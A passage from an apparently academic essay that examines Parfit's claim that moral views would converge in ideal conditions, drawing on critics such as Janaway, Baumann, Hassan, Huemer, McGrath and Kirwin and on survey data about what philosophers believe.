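Since people disagree about ethics, Parfit has to show that they would disagree much less in ideal conditions. Some disputes come from ignorance or conflicting religious beliefs, and others from self-interest or an unwillingness to lose face. Sometimes people share a principle but apply it in different circumstances, or use words like "ought" in different senses. Parfit also thinks some questions have no definite answer, perhaps including whether there is a moral objection to early abortion.

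These explanations are often plausible, but together they make the prediction hard to test, because almost any remaining dispute could fall under one of them. The fourth condition is the most troublesome. It must concern only how people reason, because if it also covered what they value, the Convergence Claim would be trivial. *outline for presentation, Nov. 5* questions whether Parfit can then count commitment to one's own beliefs as a distortion. An early abolitionist in a slave-owning town would have refused to give up her belief, and few of us think this refusal distorted her judgment.

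Parfit tests his claim on Nietzsche, who seems to reject the belief that all suffering is in itself bad for the sufferer and also bad impersonally. Parfit regards this belief as one of the most secure. Nietzsche wrote that the discipline of suffering had produced every enhancement of humanity so far. Parfit replies that Nietzsche did not meet the conditions, because he was trying to come to terms with his own suffering and reasoned badly as a result. He adds that Nietzsche contradicts himself and did not use "bad" in Parfit's sense, in which something is bad if its nature gives us a reason not to want it.

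Janaway thinks that Nietzsche would disagree even if he did use the word in this way. On Janaway's reading, Nietzsche believes that people can grow through suffering, and that they have reason to want suffering they can give meaning to in this way. Such suffering is not just a means to growth, like an unpleasant medicine, and it is hard to describe as a bad part of a good whole. But we have reason not to want suffering that remains meaningless, so suffering as such has no fixed value.

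The disagreement is most plausible for suffering such as grief. A widow may not want to stop grieving for her husband, and it would be odd to tell her that she wants only the good effects of grief. Parfit could reply that she wants to go on caring about her husband and would gladly do so without the pain. Or he could limit his claim to agony, such as the pain of touching red-hot iron, which Janaway does not think Nietzsche needs to praise. But then the agreement would cover much less than all suffering.

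Even the agreement about agony might be merely verbal. Parfit defines agony as a sensation that the person intensely dislikes, so "agony is bad" may mean little more than that people dislike what they dislike. But it means more if "bad" implies a reason to want to avoid agony. The man with the strange attitude to Tuesdays sees no such reason, even though he knows that he will dislike being in agony next Tuesday.

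### One mountain or three

Parfit has a separate argument about agreement, which concerns moral theories rather than what people would believe in ideal conditions. Kantians, consequentialists and contractualists appear to have very different ideas of right and wrong. Parfit looks for the best version of each theory and argues that all three support the same principles. Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, sets out the main steps, which are roughly these:

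1. The best Kantian theory tells us to follow the principles that everyone could rationally will to be universal laws.
2. Everyone has reasons to want what would be best from an impartial point of view, and other reasons do not decisively outweigh these. So the principles that everyone could rationally will are the ones that would make things go best.
3. The best form of consequentialism recommends the same principles, because they would make things go best if everyone accepted them.
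4. These are also very likely to be the only principles that nobody could reasonably reject, which is what contractualists look for.

Parfit concludes that the three groups are climbing the same mountain on different sides. But the second step of his argument relies on his own views about reasons, which a Kantian may not share. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, discussing the first two volumes, points out that if so, the argument shows only that, given assumptions Kantians reject, consequentialism agrees with a principle they may not hold. This could still be an important discovery about the principle, but it would not show that Kantians and consequentialists agree.

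Baumann grants that the argument works but points out a disagreement that it doesn't resolve. Suppose a man promises to water his neighbour's plants and goes to the beach instead. All three theories may condemn him. The consequentialist says he acted wrongly because things would go worse if everyone accepted a principle that allowed this. The Kantian says it's because not everyone could rationally will such a principle. They agree that he did wrong but disagree about why, and explaining why acts are wrong is a large part of what moral theories are for.

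Baumann compares this to underdetermination in the philosophy of science, where two theories can fit all the same evidence but give incompatible explanations of it. Some philosophers infer that we should not believe what either theory says about the underlying reality. If no moral verdict could ever favour one explanation of wrongness over another, we might similarly doubt that there is a truth about why acts are wrong.

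However, this comparison gives no reason to doubt the verdicts themselves. Someone who doubts that physicists know what electrons are really like can still trust their predictions about a needle on a dial. Likewise, a person who wants to know whether to water the plants can ignore the dispute between the Kantian and the consequentialist. The dispute matters more to Parfit, who wanted to show that people can discover moral truths in general, including what makes acts wrong.

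Parfit could try to remove the remaining dispute by combining the theories. His Triple Theory says that an act is wrong just when it is disallowed by a principle that passes all three tests. Baumann thinks this creates a dilemma. If the three theories remain separate, they still disagree about why acts are wrong. If the Triple Theory replaces them, Parfit has not reconciled the three traditions, since he is asking their followers to accept a different theory.

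### From agreement to truth

Even if the Convergence Claim is true, people might agree for reasons that have nothing to do with moral truth. The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks history gives evidence that agreement and moral truth are connected. He describes a trend away from slavery, torture and conquest and towards liberal values, which has lasted thousands of years and affected almost every country. In his view, the simplest explanation is that liberalism is correct and people have gradually come to see this.

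In *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Hassan accepts for the sake of argument that moral views have become more alike, but he describes several causes of agreement that he calls arational because they do not depend on good arguments. One is the fear of standing out. In an experiment that Sherif reported in 1936, people in a dark room watched a spot of light that appeared to move. Their accounts of its movement were very different at first, but became more alike when they had to give them to a group. Hassan suggests that they were afraid of looking stupid. They may instead have treated each other's reports as evidence, which would have been reasonable, but either way they came to agree about a movement that was only apparent.

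Political pressure can have similar effects. From the seventh century, non-Muslims in Islamic states had to pay a special tax, which gave them a reason to adopt their rulers' outlook. Later generations could grow up with that outlook. Agreement may also be useful whatever its content, just as a football team needs a single shirt colour but could choose red or blue.

Huemer thinks it would be an enormous coincidence if separate causes like these had moved so many societies in the same direction. Hassan replies that a genealogy of morals, an account of how values grew out of earlier emotions and social conditions, could explain the whole pattern. In Nietzsche's version, oppressed people come to value equality and compassion because these values protect them from the powerful. Societies with similar hierarchies would then develop similar values, whether or not moral facts exist.

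Hassan thinks the mere possibility of explanations like Nietzsche's undermines Huemer's argument, though he does not claim that Nietzsche's history is correct. That seems too quick, since even the best explanation usually has possible rivals, and we need to compare how well they explain the evidence. Nietzsche's account does not obviously explain the growing concern for animals, which cannot have invented new values to protect themselves. The philosopher Shaun Nichols argues that norms are more likely to survive if they fit our emotions. This explains the concern for animals better, since most people find it upsetting to watch an animal suffer.

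Huemer also argues that if disagreement would be evidence against moral realism, agreement must be evidence for it. Hassan rejects this symmetry. A simple calculation suggests that each is partly right. Suppose realism starts with a probability of 1/2. We expect widespread moral agreement with probability 0.9 if realism is true and 0.8 if it is false, since biology, culture and politics would probably produce it anyway. Finding agreement then raises the probability of realism to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 0.53, while finding disagreement lowers it to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2), or about 0.33. So Huemer is right that agreement has to count for realism if disagreement counts against it, but it may count for much less, and it counts for less the better arational causes explain it.

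The evidence also comes only from beings who happen to exist. Parfit thinks that pain would be bad in any possible world, but he predicts only what "we and others" would believe. If human beings agree because they have similar nervous systems and all start life as helpless infants, creatures with a different history might agree just as firmly about something else. The agreement might also be too vague to settle much, since believing that suffering is bad would not end Ann and Ben's quarrel about the dam.

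### Insight or a common cause

Bernard Williams thought that when scientists agree, the best explanation may be that their answer represents how things are. He did not think we could hope for such an explanation in ethics, even if everyone came to agree. Hassan finds support for this in J. L. Mackie, another critic of moral realism. Scientists who disagree about a hypothesis usually agree about what sort of evidence would settle it. People arguing about ethics use thought experiments and analogies, or try to imagine other people's lives, but they do not agree on how much these methods prove.

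Hassan adds that fear of dissent does not plausibly explain agreement in science, because scientists aim to make new discoveries. This is rather generous to scientists, who also have careers to protect. But an experiment can contradict the majority view no matter how many people want that view confirmed, and it is less clear what could do this in ethics.

Some kinds of moral agreement would still be better evidence of insight than others. Agreement would be better evidence if people had reached it independently, since matching readings from ten thermometers are weak evidence if all ten have the same fault. It would also be better evidence if people had changed their minds because of considerations that bear on the question, as Sobel requires of Michael Smith's historical cases, and if they kept their new view after the rewards and pressures had gone. Agreement with creatures whose emotions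 were very unlike ours would be especially good evidence.

People's agreement could have a common cause and still reflect insight. People agree about arithmetic partly because they have similar brains, and they are also right about it. With a thermometer, we can ask whether it would have given the same reading if the temperature had been different. It is much harder to ask whether people would still have believed that agony is bad if it had not been, if Parfit is right that this truth, like those of arithmetic, could not have been otherwise. We would then have to rely on less direct evidence about whether people formed their beliefs by good methods.

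### From disagreement to the absence of truth

Enoch, in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, examines several arguments from disagreement and concludes that moral disagreement itself has almost no weight against realism. Some of the arguments assume what they are supposed to prove. Others raise serious problems for realism that do not essentially depend on disagreement, perhaps including how anyone could know moral facts that we cannot perceive.

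Parfit and Huemer both accept that realists should expect some convergence. Sarah McGrath challenges this assumption in *Moral Realism without Convergence* (2010), arguing that we have no reason to think rational and informed people would agree about morality if realism were true. She argues that realists are committed only to trivial claims about convergence, such as the claim that people who knew every moral truth would agree about those truths. But if moral facts are additional to the non-moral facts, it is not obvious why knowing all the non-moral facts should be enough to discover the moral ones.

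A question about ordinary facts can have a right answer even when we can't agree on it. Two historians may read every surviving document about a murder and still disagree about who did it. But they disagree because evidence has been lost, whereas people in Parfit's ideal conditions have all the relevant non-moral facts. A realist who follows McGrath therefore needs to explain what the mistaken party is missing. It might be a good starting point or an ability to recognise reasons, but then we will want to know how to tell who has it.

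A form of realism that does not predict agreement among informed people also has less to gain from it. If such agreement is no more likely when realism is true than when it is false, disagreement does not count against realism, but agreement does not support it either.

*Normative realism* examines whether realists can explain how people who would never agree manage to talk about the same thing. Suppose two communities use the word "right" for different acts, and no amount of information would lead them to agree. They may disagree about what is right, or they may be using the word for two different properties and so talking past each other. A realist might point out that both communities use "right" to decide what to do and whom to blame. That would explain why their practices conflict, but it does not yet explain why both communities would be talking about the same property.

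Non-realists can also accept permanent disagreement without becoming relativists. Davis calls this position divergentism. He finds a similar idea in Ronald Dworkin's philosophy of law, which holds that legal texts have right interpretations even though interpreters may disagree after considering all the evidence.

Davis's ideal conditions are even stricter than Parfit's, since everyone also knows for certain that nobody has overlooked anything or reasoned badly. If people still disagree, at least one of them must have a false belief. The philosophers Davis defends think that moral truth depends on human responses and practices. If it does, and knowing all about these does not settle the question, it is hard to see what makes the belief false. Crispin Wright once defended a view of this kind at length but has since abandoned it.

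### Valuing different things without error

Kirwin's version of realism casts doubt on a different assumption, that people who see value clearly will all care about the same things. Kirwin prefers peanut-butter-cup ice cream to vanilla but thinks both are really good, in different ways. Preferring one does not mean judging it to be better. Even someone who dislikes all ice cream need not have made a mistake. She is missing something, but so is a colour-blind person, who need not have any false beliefs about colour.

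People can also lose the ability to appreciate something. Kirwin used to enjoy seeing foreign art-house films alone, but now she usually watches crime dramas. She still believes the films were good, much as she might believe it on someone else's word. So two people could agree about the value of a film, or of a Rothko, while only one of them wants to see it. If this is right, realists can accept lasting differences in what people want, even if they expect agreement about what is good.

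Kirwin argues that even a fully informed person may be unable to appreciate everything, since some ways of appreciating value may exclude others for reasons besides the shortness of life. Idealised people might therefore still want different things. She discusses Williams's version of the painter Gauguin, who has to choose between his art and his family, though she suspects that better social arrangements could remove that conflict. Clara's choice may be a better example, since no change in society would let her have both the nun's certainty and the doubter's pleasure in open questions.

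Kirwin does not excuse every difference in values. She thinks someone may be wrong, and even deserve blame, for putting personal loyalty before justice in a particular case. She also thinks people can be mistaken when they claim to see value. In her example of the professor's study, a visitor who sees small pink elephants among the orchids has no special expertise in pink elephants.

But other visitors can look for the elephants and find none. Suppose Caligula says he sees a value in cruelty that the rest of us cannot see. We need a way to distinguish him from the admirer of Rothko, and the comparison with expertise does not provide one. We cannot simply go by what most people see, because Kirwin allows that the ability to appreciate a particular value may be rare.

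### What philosophers believe

Parfit was most troubled by disagreement among experts, and Hassan says that his own arguments about arational causes do not obviously apply to moral philosophers. The views of professional philosophers therefore look like useful evidence. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report on the PhilPapers Survey. In 2009 they surveyed 931 philosophers from 99 departments on 30 philosophical questions. In 2020 they surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers, mainly from North America, Europe and Australasia according to Daily Nous' *What Philosophers Believe*, on 100 questions.

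A survey like this can show how opinion about normative ethics divides, but not how it would divide in ideal conditions. Philosophers do not know all the relevant facts, and many have defended their views in print and would be embarrassed to give them up. They have also often read the same books and had the same teachers. So their disagreements do not refute the Convergence Claim, and if they agreed, their shared education might be the reason.

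Asking philosophers which moral theory they favour may also be a poor way to measure how much they disagree about what to do. If Parfit's argument about the three theories is right, a Kantian and a consequentialist could give different answers to the survey but agree about every act. Two consequentialists who gave the same answer could still disagree about Ann's dam because they have different ideas of what makes an outcome good.

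Bourget and Chalmers also collected data on how views had changed since 2009. These changes would be more informative if we knew what caused them. New arguments may have persuaded people, or older philosophers may have retired and been replaced by younger ones with different teachers.

In the third volume of *On What Matters*, Parfit replied in detail to philosophers who had criticised him, and decided that his remaining differences with two of them, Gibbard and Railton, were fairly small. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that this does not remove the worry about disagreement among peers, because plenty of other able philosophers still disagree. The reviewer thinks philosophers go on disagreeing partly because the strongest considerations on most issues do not all support the same view.
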